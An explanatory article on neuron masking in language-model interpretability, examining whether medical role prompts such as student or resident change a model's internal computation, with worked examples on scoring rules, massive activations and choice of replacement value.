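# Neuron masking as a test of whether a prompt induces distinct pathways in a language model

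## What is neuron masking, and what would a distinct pathway be?

Neuron masking is a method for studying the inside of a neural network. While the network runs, a researcher overwrites some of the numbers it computes on its way to an output, usually with zero, and measures how much worse the output gets. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to find out what a trained network computes and which of its parts are responsible. One narrow use is to test whether two differently worded prompts make a large language model compute its answers differently.

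Developers of medical question-answering systems often open the prompt with a role, such as medical student, resident or attending physician, and some build systems in which several such roles confer. In *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation*, Liang, Lai and colleagues (2025) masked neurons to test whether the role changes the model's computation or only the style of its reply. If only the style changes, a "resident" and an "attending physician" would give the same opinion in different words, and having them confer would not add a second opinion.

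### From a prompt to an answer letter

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) studies how models handle multiple-choice tests. One of its questions is "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", with the options A (yellow), B (grey), C (blue) and D (pink). The prompt ends with "The correct answer is:", and the model has to supply what comes next.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Olmo 7B Instruct, one of the models in the corn experiment, has 32 layers. Each layer adds another vector to the one it receives. The running total is called the hidden state, or residual stream, and each of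 its entries is a hidden-state coordinate.

A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of heads, each of which gives weights to the current and earlier positions in the text and copies information from the heavily weighted ones into the current position. This is how "yellow" in the first sentence can affect the final colon, where the model has to answer. The other part, the MLP block (or feed-forward block), works on one position at a time. Up to some normalisation steps, and with the symbols slightly changed from Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a layer computes

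$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \sum_u n_u\, w_u, \qquad n_u = g(x^{\text{mid}} \cdot k_u).$$

Each $u$ is an MLP neuron. The vector $k_u$ is a pattern that the neuron responds to, $g$ is a fixed non-linear function, and the neuron's activation $n_u$ is a single number that measures how strongly the pattern is present. The neuron multiplies its output vector $w_u$ by $n_u$ and adds the result to the hidden state. Many newer models multiply in a second learned pattern, called a gate, but the activation is still one number per neuron. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) defines the neuron as that number. Training fixes $k_u$ and $w_u$, but the activations can change from prompt to prompt, so a role line can affect the answer by changing them. A role line can also affect the answer without going through any MLP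 neuron, because attention heads add their output directly to the hidden state.

Some papers also use "neuron" to mean a hidden-state coordinate, but masking one has a different effect. Zeroing an MLP neuron removes one term from the sum above, while zeroing a hidden-state coordinate erases everything the earlier layers have added to it. Below, "unit" means either an MLP neuron or a hidden-state coordinate.

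After the last layer, the model compares the hidden state at the final position with a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives each token a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Wiegreffe and colleagues take the most probable of A, B, C and D as the model's answer. Accuracy is the share of questions for which that letter is correct.

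To answer the corn question correctly, a model must arrive at "yellow" and match it to the letter A. Every model in the experiment produced the right colour without options, but some did badly when given lettered options. In Olmo 7B Instruct, a single attention head in layer 24 accounted for most of the letter choice. Attention in later layers widened the right letter's lead, while the MLP blocks raised the scores of all four letters together. So if masking lowers accuracy on a multiple-choice medical exam, you can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model lost the medical fact or only the ability to match it to a letter.

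### Why overwrite a unit instead of watching it

Researchers call the overwriting ablation. The model runs on the same question, under the same prompt, with the same weights. At the chosen unit the researcher puts in a value by force, and everything downstream of that unit follows from the forced value. Causal inference has a notation for this, the do-operator, which marks a value that the experimenter sets, as opposed to one that the experimenter merely observes:

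$$\text{effect of } u = F(x) - F(x \mid do(n_u = 0)),$$

where $F$ can be any measure of the output, for instance the right letter's logit. In a masking test, $F$ is accuracy over a whole exam and the researcher sets many units at once. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and 74 with the mask in place. The accuracy drop is 6 points, and since nothing else changed between the two runs, the overwriting caused it.

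Watching a unit gives much weaker evidence than masking it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, treats high activation only as a first screening, because a later layer may cancel what a highly active unit writes. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), the output of the MLP block in layer 31 of a model, read on its own, favours the correct answer by 15.67 logits on average, against −0.16 for a random token. This is the strongest signal from any single MLP block, yet the paper classes the block as causally redundant.

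A search for neurons that respond to a particular question can also miss neurons that affect the answer. Yavuz gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten questions about capital cities with two options each, and selected twelve MLP neurons by how much removing them hurt the model's performance. Their activations hardly varied between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53, so such a search would have missed them. Yet zeroing them cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 per cent, while zeroing twelve random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect.

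The same experiment shows that an ablation effect establishes only that the output depends on a unit, not what information the unit carries, if any. When Yavuz overwrote the twelve neurons with the values they take on other capital questions, the lead did not change. The answer depended on these neurons being at their usual level, but there was no sign that they carried information specific to Paris.

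### Three meanings of a distinct pathway

Two prompt conditions might place different role lines before the corn question or the same medical exam, such as "you are a medical student" in one run and "you are a resident" in the other. The activations will differ because the tokens differ and attention carries information from the role line into later positions. Even a change of punctuation would make them differ, so this is trivial. The interesting question is whether the model arrives at the answer differently. A pathway here means the units and connections that the answer causally depends on under a given prompt. "The two prompts induce distinct pathways" can then mean at least three things.

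**The answer depends on different units under the student and resident prompts.** Let $D_P(M)$ be the accuracy drop under prompt $P$ when the researcher applies mask $M$, and let $M_P$ be the mask selected under $P$. In the clearest case, $D_{\text{student}}(M_{\text{student}})$ and $D_{\text{resident}}(M_{\text{resident}})$ are large, while $D_{\text{student}}(M_{\text{resident}})$ and $D_{\text{resident}}(M_{\text{student}})$ are small.

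Such patterns exist, at least between tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted the important MLP neurons for six tasks, including addition and school science questions, in five models. Zeroing a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 29.4 or 26.8 points more, depending on the scoring method, than zeroing the other tasks' neurons did on average. With whole attention heads and MLP blocks in place of single neurons, the gap shrank to 0.7 or 5.4 points. Whether tasks appear to use different units therefore depends on how finely one divides the model. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that zeroing the neurons specific to a culture did the most harm to the prediction of text related to that culture. Both studies varied the material being processed. Changing only the role line in front of an identical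 question is a much smaller change, and it would be surprising if two role lines separated as cleanly as addition and science questions do.

**The same units carry different values.** *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) examines four-option factual questions that models answered correctly after a neutral sentence and wrongly after a persuasive passage. In Llama-3, one attention head in layer 17 had the largest effect on this switch, and MLP layers contributed far less. (A head writes a whole vector, so it is larger than a unit in the sense used here, but the same reasoning applies.) The head copies whichever option it attends to. It attends to the right option after the neutral sentence and to the option the passage argues for after the persuasive passage. A list of the parts involved would include this head under both prompts, and the only difference is which option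 it copies.

**The answer depends on the same units to different degrees.** Both prompts use the units in some mask $M$, but under the resident prompt the model still performs fairly well without them, so $D_{\text{student}}(M)$ exceeds $D_{\text{resident}}(M)$. If one prompt does not need the units at all, this becomes a case of different units. The two cases differ only in degree, so a researcher who reports "distinct" or "shared" pathways has chosen a cutoff between them.

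Masking can test whether two prompts use different units, by swapping masks between the prompts, and whether they rely on the same units to different degrees, by applying one mask under both prompts and comparing the drops in accuracy. It can barely detect whether the same units carry different values under each prompt. Zeroing a unit erases its value, whatever it was, so two prompts can send different information through the same units, produce the same answer letter, and lose the same accuracy under the mask. The persuasion experiment revealed the difference because the answers changed, but two role prompts that produce mostly the same answers give no such clue. To detect different values, a researcher has to copy activations from one prompt's run into the other's.

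Neuron masking also cannot show how units connect, so even a perfect result would identify only the units of a pathway. Ablating a unit alters everything downstream of it, and the resulting drop is a total over all the routes from that unit to the output. Ferrando and colleagues describe a finer technique, path patching, which can change what a component sends along one route without changing the others, as a plain mask cannot.

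### The test in five steps

1. Choose the prompts. The researcher writes two or more prompt conditions and puts each of them before the same exam questions, usually together with a neutral prompt for reference.
2. Score the units. Ablating every unit separately would take a separate run for each, and a model has hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons, so researchers use a cheap stand-in. They measure how far each unit's activation moves between the neutral prompt and the role prompt, or they compute an attribution score, which multiplies that movement by the output's sensitivity to the unit.
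3. Select a mask. The highest-scoring units, often the top few per cent in a handful of layers, become the mask for that prompt.
4. Ablate. The model takes the exam again under the same prompt while the researcher overwrites the masked units.
5. Compare accuracy. Each prompt now has an accuracy drop, and the researcher asks whether the drops differ by more than chance would produce.

Accuracy is a coarse measure for the last step because it drops only when an answer changes from right to wrong. A mask can therefore shrink the correct letter's lead over the other letters on every question without changing the score.

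The procedure can also be used outside medicine. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) zeroed neurons linked to syntax in a primed and an unprimed condition, and compared the drop in performance with the drop from zeroing random neurons, drawn five times with different seeds. In the unprimed condition, zeroing the targeted neurons lowered performance by at most about 3 per cent, an effect small enough that its interpretation depends heavily on the controls.

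- A dose-response curve repeats the test with smaller and larger masks, to show whether the damage grows with the number of units removed.
- A matched random mask removes equally many units of the same type from the same layers, chosen by lot, and so measures what the model loses when any such units go.
- A change of replacement value, from zero to the unit's average or to its value on another input, checks whether the damage comes from the zero itself.
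- Cross-prompt masking applies the mask selected under one prompt while the model runs under another, to test whether the units matter specifically to the prompt that picked them out.
- Mask overlap, the number of units that two masks share divided by the number that appear in either, shows whether the masks differ enough for a swap to reveal anything.

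## Which units does the test select?

A mask holds the highest-scoring units, so the scoring rule decides what the test can find. A researcher can score a unit by its activation, by the change in its activation between prompts, or by attribution. Write $a_u$ for the activation of unit $u$ under the role prompt, $a_u^0$ for its activation under the neutral prompt, and $F$ for the right letter's lead over the best wrong letter, in logits. Then

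$$\text{activation score} = |a_u|, \qquad \text{change score} = |a_u - a_u^0|, \qquad \text{attribution score} = \left|(a_u - a_u^0)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_u}\right|.$$

The activation score measures how large the unit's value is. The change and attribution scores are the two shortcuts from step 2 of the test. The gradient $\partial F/\partial a_u$ is the rate at which $F$ changes with the unit's activation. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all units, so attribution takes little more compute than recording activations.

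Three invented units show how badly the scores can disagree.

| | Neutral prompt | Role prompt | Gradient | Activation score | Change score | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 100 | 99.5 | 0.1 | **99.5** | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Unit 2 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | **1.4** | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | **2.0** |

Each score ranks a different unit first. Unit 1 has a large activation under both prompts, and the role line barely changes it. Unit 2's activation changes the most, but its gradient is zero, so a small change to it has no effect on the answer. Only the attribution score predicts an effect on the answer. The role line raises unit 3 from 0.5 to 1.5, which should shift the correct letter's lead by about 2 logits. This prediction extrapolates linearly from a small change to a large one, so it can be wrong, and different attribution methods can give different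 scores for the same units.

The attribution score above estimates the effect of returning a unit from its role value to its neutral value, so it does not predict the effect of setting the unit to zero. By the same straight-line estimate, zeroing unit 1 removes 99.5 × 0.1, or about 10 logits, and zeroing unit 3 removes only 3. Zeroing unit 1 therefore does the most damage, even though that unit has almost nothing to do with the role. A researcher who wants to know what the role line adds should score the distance to the neutral value and write that value in, while one who wants to know what the answer depends on altogether should score the distance to whatever value the ablation will write.

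Liang and colleagues score each hidden-state coordinate by how much it changes when the role line is added to the prompt. They average the coordinate over all tokens of the prompt, once with the role line and once without, and take the absolute difference. Their introduction describes the score as "activation/gradient-based", but the formula in their methods contains no gradient. A layer's score is the mean difference over its coordinates. They keep the four highest-scoring layers, select the top 5 per cent of coordinates in each for the main experiments, and zero those coordinates at every token.

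Masks built this way can contain many units like unit 2, whose activation changes with the role line but doesn't affect the answer. They can also miss the pathway itself. If a student prompt and a resident prompt share one pathway, many of its units should have similar activations under both prompts and the neutral prompt, so a change score would rank those units last.

### Coordinates that are large on almost any input

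Unlike an MLP neuron, a hidden-state coordinate is part of the input to every later layer, and whatever one layer adds to it stays until another layer cancels it. A few coordinates reach very large values. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found two such coordinates in LLaMA2-7B, with values up to about 2,600, while the median magnitude in the hidden state is about 0.2. They call a value a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median. Massive activations occur on very few tokens, typically the first one and some punctuation marks, and they hardly depend on the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they are also nearly constant across tasks in the newer Qwen3-4B.

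When Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed four massive activations in one layer of LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 69 to 37 per cent. Zeroing the same number of ordinary-sized values did no harm, and neither did replacing the massive ones with their averages. Like Yavuz's twelve neurons, massive activations have to be at their usual level but carry almost no information about the particular input. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Zeroing the six largest activations roughly halved the accuracy of next-token prediction, from 41 to 21 per cent, while zeroing six random ones made almost no difference.

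The collapse does not happen in every model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the zeroing in a wide range of models and measured perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.3 to over 18,000. In Phi-4 it rose only from 6.1 to 6.2, and in Gemma-3-12B it hardly changed. They found no clear indicator of which models would collapse, and they did not test Qwen, the model family that Liang and colleagues masked.

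Part of the damage probably comes from what a massive coordinate does to its neighbours. Before a layer's attention part or MLP block reads the hidden state $h$, a normalisation step divides it by its length. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the usual formula, with $d$ for the number of coordinates:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

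Zeroing one coordinate of a hidden state also rescales all the others when the state is normalized. For example, a hidden state with coordinates 1000, 3 and 4 has a length of about 1000, so after RMS normalization the 3 reaches the next block as roughly 0.005. Zeroing the 1000 reduces the length to 5, and the 3 then arrives as roughly 1.04, 200 times as large.

Work on the weights of later layers fits this indirect route. *Which the Eye Fears* (Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues, 2026) examined three Llama models and one Qwen3 model and found that most of the weights through which later layers read the hidden state respond unusually weakly to massive coordinates, even though those coordinates are still large after normalisation. Every later layer therefore reads the massive coordinates, but mostly through weights that reduce their effect. The weights that produce attention keys, the vectors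 that determine how much attention a token attracts, are a partial exception. They damp massive coordinates only modestly, and tokens with massive activations attract a great deal of attention, so zeroing can disturb attention as well.

This matters for the role test because Liang and colleagues masked hidden-state coordinates in Qwen2.5 models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that massive activations in the 7B version appear in the fourth and fifth of its 28 layers and disappear in the last two. A mask in almost any layer in between could include them.

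A change score can select a coordinate that varies little relative to its size, if the coordinate is large enough. The largest value in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 across texts, with a standard deviation of 141. That standard deviation is under 6 per cent of the average but several hundred times the size of a median coordinate. If a role line changes such a coordinate by 1 per cent, the absolute change is about 26, which ranks it above nearly every other coordinate in the layer. Dividing each change by the coordinate's usual spread across inputs would remove this advantage.

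A score that uses gradients can still favor units with large activations. *Less is MoE* (2026) uses gradients with respect to the weights to score dimensions inside a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through only some of its MLP blocks. Each of those gradients contains the activation as a factor. The twelve top-scoring dimensions were extreme activation outliers, although much smaller than massive activations in the strict sense. The attribution score defined above uses the gradient with respect to the activation, so it does not have this particular bias.

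### What an average over tokens mixes in

Scoring a unit requires a single number, but a prompt produces one activation per token. Liang and colleagues average each unit's activations over the whole prompt. Their neutral prompt is a single sentence asking for the most appropriate answer, while their role prompts add background and behavioural guidance, so the two averages are over different text, usually of different lengths.

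Suppose a unit has activation 3 on every instruction token and 1 on every question token, whatever the prompt. With 20 instruction tokens and 100 question tokens, its mean activation is 1.33. With 100 instruction tokens before the same question, its mean is 2. The change score is 0.67, even though the unit's activation on the question tokens is the same in both prompts. The difference of means combines the unit's activation on the extra instruction tokens, the question's smaller weight in the mean of a longer prompt, and any real change in how the model processes the question. Only the third is relevant to how the model reaches its answer.

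Massive activations make this problem worse when they occur only on the first token, as they do in LLaMA2-13B. The largest activation in that model, about 1,264, adds 12.6 to its coordinate's mean over 100 tokens but only 8.4 over 150. Adding 50 tokens to a 100-token prompt, whether or not they are medical, therefore lowers that mean by about 4.2, in a model whose median activation is 0.4.

It is unclear whether Qwen2.5 has the same problem. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report massive activations on only a few tokens in the Llama and Qwen families, while Fahradyan and colleagues report them on every token in Qwen2.5. They may disagree partly because they define the term differently, since Fahradyan and colleagues track the few largest values at each token and average them. If every token has a similar large value, prompt length will shift the mean much less.

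Averaging across tokens also hides changes that matter. If a unit's activation changes by 10 at the final position of a 200-token prompt, where the model answers, and nowhere else, its average changes by only 0.05.

A researcher can avoid most of this by reading activations only at the final token. Both prompts end in the same token, so the activations are directly comparable, and anything in the role line that affects the letter must have reached that position by the last layer. However, the score then misses units that act on earlier tokens, such as the name of a drug in the middle of the question.

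Comparing activations only on the question's tokens lets the test select units whose activation rises on one word and falls on another. The question is identical under both prompts, so the researcher can take the absolute difference at each token and then average. Averaging first would let the rises and falls cancel. Using only the question's tokens also excludes the role line and the first token of the prompt. The question still starts at a later position in the longer prompt, but padding the neutral prompt to the same length would fix this.

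The choice of token position strongly affects which units rank highest. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ranked MLP neurons in four language models by how well each one separated correct answers from false ones. Masks of the top 50 neurons at different token positions had an overlap of at most 0.03. At a single position, masks based on a neuron's raw activation and on its estimated share of its block's output had an overlap of at most 0.04, yet detectors built on the two measures performed almost equally well. Two masks for the same prompt can therefore differ almost completely because of the token position or activation measure chosen.

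### Selecting on one set of questions and testing on another

When many units are scored on perhaps only a few hundred questions, some will score high by luck. If the researcher then measures the accuracy drop on the same questions, the result will overstate the effect of masking those units. Attribution scores are especially prone to this error because they use the correct answers and favour units that happen to keep those answers narrowly ahead on these particular questions. Researchers can avoid the error by choosing the mask on one set of questions and measuring the drop on another.

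A change score doesn't use an answer key, so the bias should be smaller, but the mask can still contain units that respond to the vocabulary of the selection questions. Liang and colleagues don't describe a separate selection set. They could easily have drawn one from the American part of MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions, because they tested on only 1,273 of that part's 12,723 questions.

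In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) found that masking a selected set of neurons can have only a modest effect on new questions. They trained a classifier to recognise hallucinations, here meaning wrong answers, from 348,160 MLP activations in Gemma 3 4B, with a penalty that made it rely on very few, and it kept nine. Zeroing those nine neurons lowered accuracy on held-out trivia questions from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, a statistically significant drop. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 per cent, so only about 1 point of the 2.4-point drop is specific to the selected neurons.

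The selection was also unstable. When Cavus and colleagues repeated it on resampled questions, the average overlap between the selected sets ranged from 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the dataset. Across three datasets, 19 of the 22 neurons they examined correlated strongly with some neuron outside the selected set, so the classifier could have used that neuron almost as well. A role study can use the overlap between resampled sets as a baseline. If two masks for the *same* role, chosen on different questions, overlap by only 0.5, then an overlap of 0.5 between the student mask and the resident mask is not evidence that the roles differ.

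### Easy to decode, hard to control

Even units that the test selects consistently may carry information about the answer without influencing it. Vankadaru and colleagues tested this for medical hallucinations. They asked four models, three of them specialised in medicine, questions from four medical datasets. They then trained a probe (a linear classifier) to predict from one layer's activations whether the model's answer was false. The probe's AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.86. AUROC is the probability that the probe rates a random false answer as more likely to be false than a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5.

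Then, on held-out questions, they steered the neurons most associated with hallucination, shifting their activations up or down during the run. Steering these neurons changed the models' output by 0.012 on their measure. Steering random neurons changed it by 0.008, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, −0.0002 to 0.0096, includes zero. Stronger steering did not help. None of the 16 comparisons across models and datasets was significant after correction for multiple testing. Several had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers and could hardly have detected an effect, but those with more showed no advantage either. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), steering along the directions its probes found corrected 0 per cent of hallucinations.

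A likely reason is redundancy. In the medical models, 500 random neurons from the best layer supported detection nearly as well as the best selected set (0.807 against 0.808 in one model). When information is spread that widely, it can be detected from almost any group of neurons, and changing a few of them leaves many copies intact. The units whose activations change in response to a role line may be no better as targets for intervention.

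Selecting units by activation differences does sometimes find ones that affect the model's performance. In *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, averaged each MLP neuron's activation over each solution, and kept neurons whose average was positive in one group and negative in the other. They steered these neurons only on problems that a separate predictor flagged as likely failures. This raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 47.8 to 60.9 per cent on held-out problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Those percentages are consistent with 11 and 14 correct answers out of 23, a gain of three problems. On GSM8K, a much larger set of school mathematics problems, the gain was 0.8 points. Steering random neurons made the model worse. The selection score in this study depended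 on which solutions were correct, unlike a score that measures how activations change between two role prompts.

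## What should be written in place of a masked activation?

A mask lists the units to overwrite but not the value to write into them, and there is no value that simply means "this unit is absent". *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) points out that, in transformers generally, an ablation has to write some value, and the rest of the network then computes with that value. The accuracy drop therefore depends on the value as well as on the units.

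Researchers mostly choose among four values.

- Zero ablation writes 0 on every input. An effect shows that the answer depends on the unit having its usual value instead of 0.
- Mean ablation writes the unit's average over a reference set of prompts, which should not include the test questions. An effect shows that the answer depends on how the unit varies from prompt to prompt.
- Resampling writes the value the unit takes on a different input, such as another exam question under the same role. An effect shows that the unit's value differs between the two inputs in a way that matters.
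- Patching from a chosen prompt writes the value the unit takes on one particular prompt, which the researcher picks because it differs in a known respect. An effect shows that this difference reaches the answer through the unit.

The first two are easy to compare if one splits the activation of unit $u$ on input $x$ into an average and a deviation, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does for attention heads:

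$$a_u(x) = \mu_u + \delta_u(x).$$

Zero ablation removes both the unit's mean activation $\mu_u$ and the input's deviation from it, $\delta_u(x)$, while mean ablation removes only $\delta_u(x)$. So when zeroing a unit does great damage and setting it to its mean does none, as with the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, only the unit's mean matters to the answer.

### Why zero need not mean "off"

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose that each unit has a resting activation, which it takes when the input contains nothing relevant to it. The resting activation is often 0 but doesn't have to be. Ablation would then lower performance both by removing the information the unit was supplying and by giving the model a value far from the resting one, which acts as noise in every later layer. A drop in performance is evidence about a pathway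 only to the extent that it comes from the lost information.

They looked at single numbers inside attention heads. Most were spread symmetrically around 0, but a minority were not, and some had two separate peaks, neither at 0. They left out MLP neurons because the activation function favours positive values, so we can't assume that MLP neurons are also mostly centred on 0. That assumption is certainly false for the massive hidden-state coordinates, which have values in the hundreds or thousands.

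One test in Mistral 7B overwrote a random half of these attention activations with various replacement values to isolate the effect of the value written. The intact model predicted the next token correctly 60.1 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 51.3 per cent with each unit's most common value, 49.7 with its mean and 48.0 with zero. With values taken from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, it fell to between 17.9 and 27.0 per cent. Resampling can therefore reduce accuracy more than writing in a constant, and the choice of input to resample from matters a great deal.

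Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a formula for how far a replacement moves a unit. They paired true statements with false ones that differ in a single fact. In each of four models, they found one or two MLP neurons that accounted for more than half of the model's true-or-false verdict. Let $a$ be such a neuron's activation on a statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner statement, with midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and difference $\Delta = a' - a$. A written value $v$ then has the position

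$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}.$$

At $\lambda = +1$ the neuron keeps its own value, at $-1$ it takes its partner's, and at 0 it sits halfway between them. Zero ablation sets $\lambda$ to $2m/\Delta$, which can be almost any value. For example, if a neuron had activation 5 on the true statement and 4 on the false one, writing 0 on the true statement would give $\lambda = -9$, far beyond the neuron's value on the false statement. Writing 0 on the false statement would give $\lambda = +9$, even further from the true statement's value than the original 4. So neither run would cleanly remove the true-or-false signal.

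Ahmad and colleagues report that neurons specialised for a task rarely have a resting activation of 0. Mean ablation does better on average than setting activations to 0, but it can still do badly on individual pairs, because the gap between the mean and the midpoint is divided by $\Delta$, which may be small. This distance reached 5.1 in their data. Resampling from a balanced pool of true and false statements gives the neuron roughly the value it already had half the time.

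### Twelve neurons that pass the usual checks

The experiment on capital cities is the most instructive because Yavuz applied several replacement values to the same twelve MLP neurons. To choose them, Yavuz zeroed every neuron in layers 14 and 21 of Qwen3-0.6B one at a time, then took the six that did the most damage and the next six by estimated effect (activation times gradient). Yavuz made all interventions at the last token of the prompt.

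Zeroing the twelve neurons cut the correct letter's lead by 27 per cent, which zeroing random neurons did not do, and the group also passed stricter checks. Yavuz zeroed all 4,096 possible subsets of the twelve and found that the damage from a subset was almost exactly the sum of the damage from its members. The subsets that did the most damage on one phrasing of a question also did the most on other phrasings, with rank correlations between 0.96 and 1.00. One neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after the two options were swapped. On ten new questions, zeroing the group still cut the lead by 24 per cent. These results alone might lead a researcher to claim that the group is a circuit for capital cities.

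But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions, or with the average over those questions, barely changed the lead. The lead changed by 0.00 of its original size when the other question had the same correct letter, and rose by 0.01 when it had the opposite one. So the neurons showed no sign of carrying either the answer letter or the city.

Resampling a neuron's activation from another question moves it only about 5 per cent as far as zeroing does, since the typical deviation is 0.12 and the typical size is 2.53. It is plausible given the near-perfect additivity, though not proven by it, that damage is proportional to distance. If so, resampling should remove about 5 per cent of the 27 per cent of the lead that zeroing removes, or a little over 1 per cent of the lead. Even that is probably too high, because some neurons will move up and others down.

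The model was small, the ten questions were easy, and the test covered only the last token. The neurons might vary more on questions about something other than capitals. But the result shows that a matched random mask is no substitute for testing a different replacement value. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers did no harm, so the twelve neurons passed that control. In a second study, on questions that require two facts, Yavuz found neurons for which values from other questions were about as harmful as zeros, so resampling doesn't remove every effect.

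In some other experiments, the choice of value matters less. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for school mathematics. Replacing their outputs with zeros lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 40.6 points, and replacing them with means lowered it by 36.3, a difference smaller than the variation between subsamples of questions. Li and Subramani repeated their six-task experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions as with zeros.

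Oskin found that the effect of the replacement value depended on which parts of the model were replaced. Replacing the parts that a prediction depended on gave results within seven points of each other for zero, mean and resampled values. When the ablation kept those parts and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases with zeros but only 3 per cent with resampled values. Most of what the model writes at a position opposes the token it eventually predicts, and zeroing removes this opposition. Zeroing a role mask that contains such opposing units could therefore increase the right letter's lead and hide the damage from zeroing the mask's other units.

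### When zero is too weak

Setting activations to zero can also have too little effect. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) searched several models for MLP neurons that activate mostly on one or two languages. In one test they asked Llama-3.1-8B simple questions in one language and tried to make it reply in another. Adding the target language's average activations to that language's neurons worked 43.3 per cent of the time. Zeroing the input language's neurons as well raised this to 55.4 per cent.

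In another test, they gave the model 70 English questions and switched off the neurons for English, then French and other widely used languages one after another, to see which language it would fall back on. Setting the activations to zero did not produce the effect they wanted. They had to set them to $-1$ in Llama-3.1-8B and used $-2.5$ in Mistral-Nemo, where even $-2$ was not enough.

They don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that their method found only 151 English-specific neurons in Llama, even at the most generous cutoff, compared with 1,965 for German. The model presumably processes much of its English with neurons that also serve other languages, and zeroing the 151 doesn't remove those.

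A negative value removes a neuron's usual contribution and also subtracts its output vector from the hidden state. At an activation of $-2.5$, the model subtracts 2.5 times that vector. If the neuron normally pushes the output towards English, it now pushes the output away from English in a way that ordinary text may never produce. This is a reasonable way to steer a model, but it is poor evidence of what the model relied on beforehand, because a large enough push along many directions will change the output. In a role test, a researcher who adjusts the value until accuracy falls can also no longer compare roles, since that comparison requires a value fixed in advance by the same rule for every prompt.

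### Writing in the neutral prompt's value

For two role prompts, the most useful rule is to write in the value each unit takes when the same question follows the neutral prompt. In the notation used for the scores, with $F$ for the right letter's lead and $a_u^0$ for the neutral activation, the two effects are

$$E_{\text{zero}} = F(x) - F(x \mid do(a_u = 0)), \qquad E_{\text{neutral}} = F(x) - F(x \mid do(a_u = a_u^0)).$$

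Replacing a unit's activation with zero measures whether the unit matters at all under the role prompt. Replacing it with the activation the unit has without the role line measures whether the change the role line made to the unit matters. Liang and colleagues used zeros, so their drops measure the former, although they were asking what roles change.

The two can disagree completely. Suppose a unit's activation on every question is 4.0 under the neutral prompt, 4.2 under the student prompt and 6.0 under the resident prompt, and each 1.0 of activation adds 0.5 to the right letter's lead. The model answers all ten exam questions correctly under both roles. The right letter leads by 0.6 on two questions, by 1.5 on three and by 4.0 on five, and for simplicity these leads are the same for both roles.

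| | Student prompt | Resident prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Lead removed by writing 0 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Answers lost | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Lead removed by writing 4.0 (neutral) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Answers lost | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

With zeros, accuracy drops by 50 points under both roles, and the researcher reports a shared pathway. With neutral values, accuracy doesn't change under the student role but drops by 20 points under the resident role, because only the resident line changed the unit enough to affect any answers. Zeroing hid this difference because it removed enough from both runs to flip every close question, and no question had a lead between 2.1 and 3.0 that could have distinguished them. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, with the neutral prompt as the partner, the neutral value is $-1$ for both roles by construction, while 0 is at $-5$ for the resident and $-41$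 for the student.

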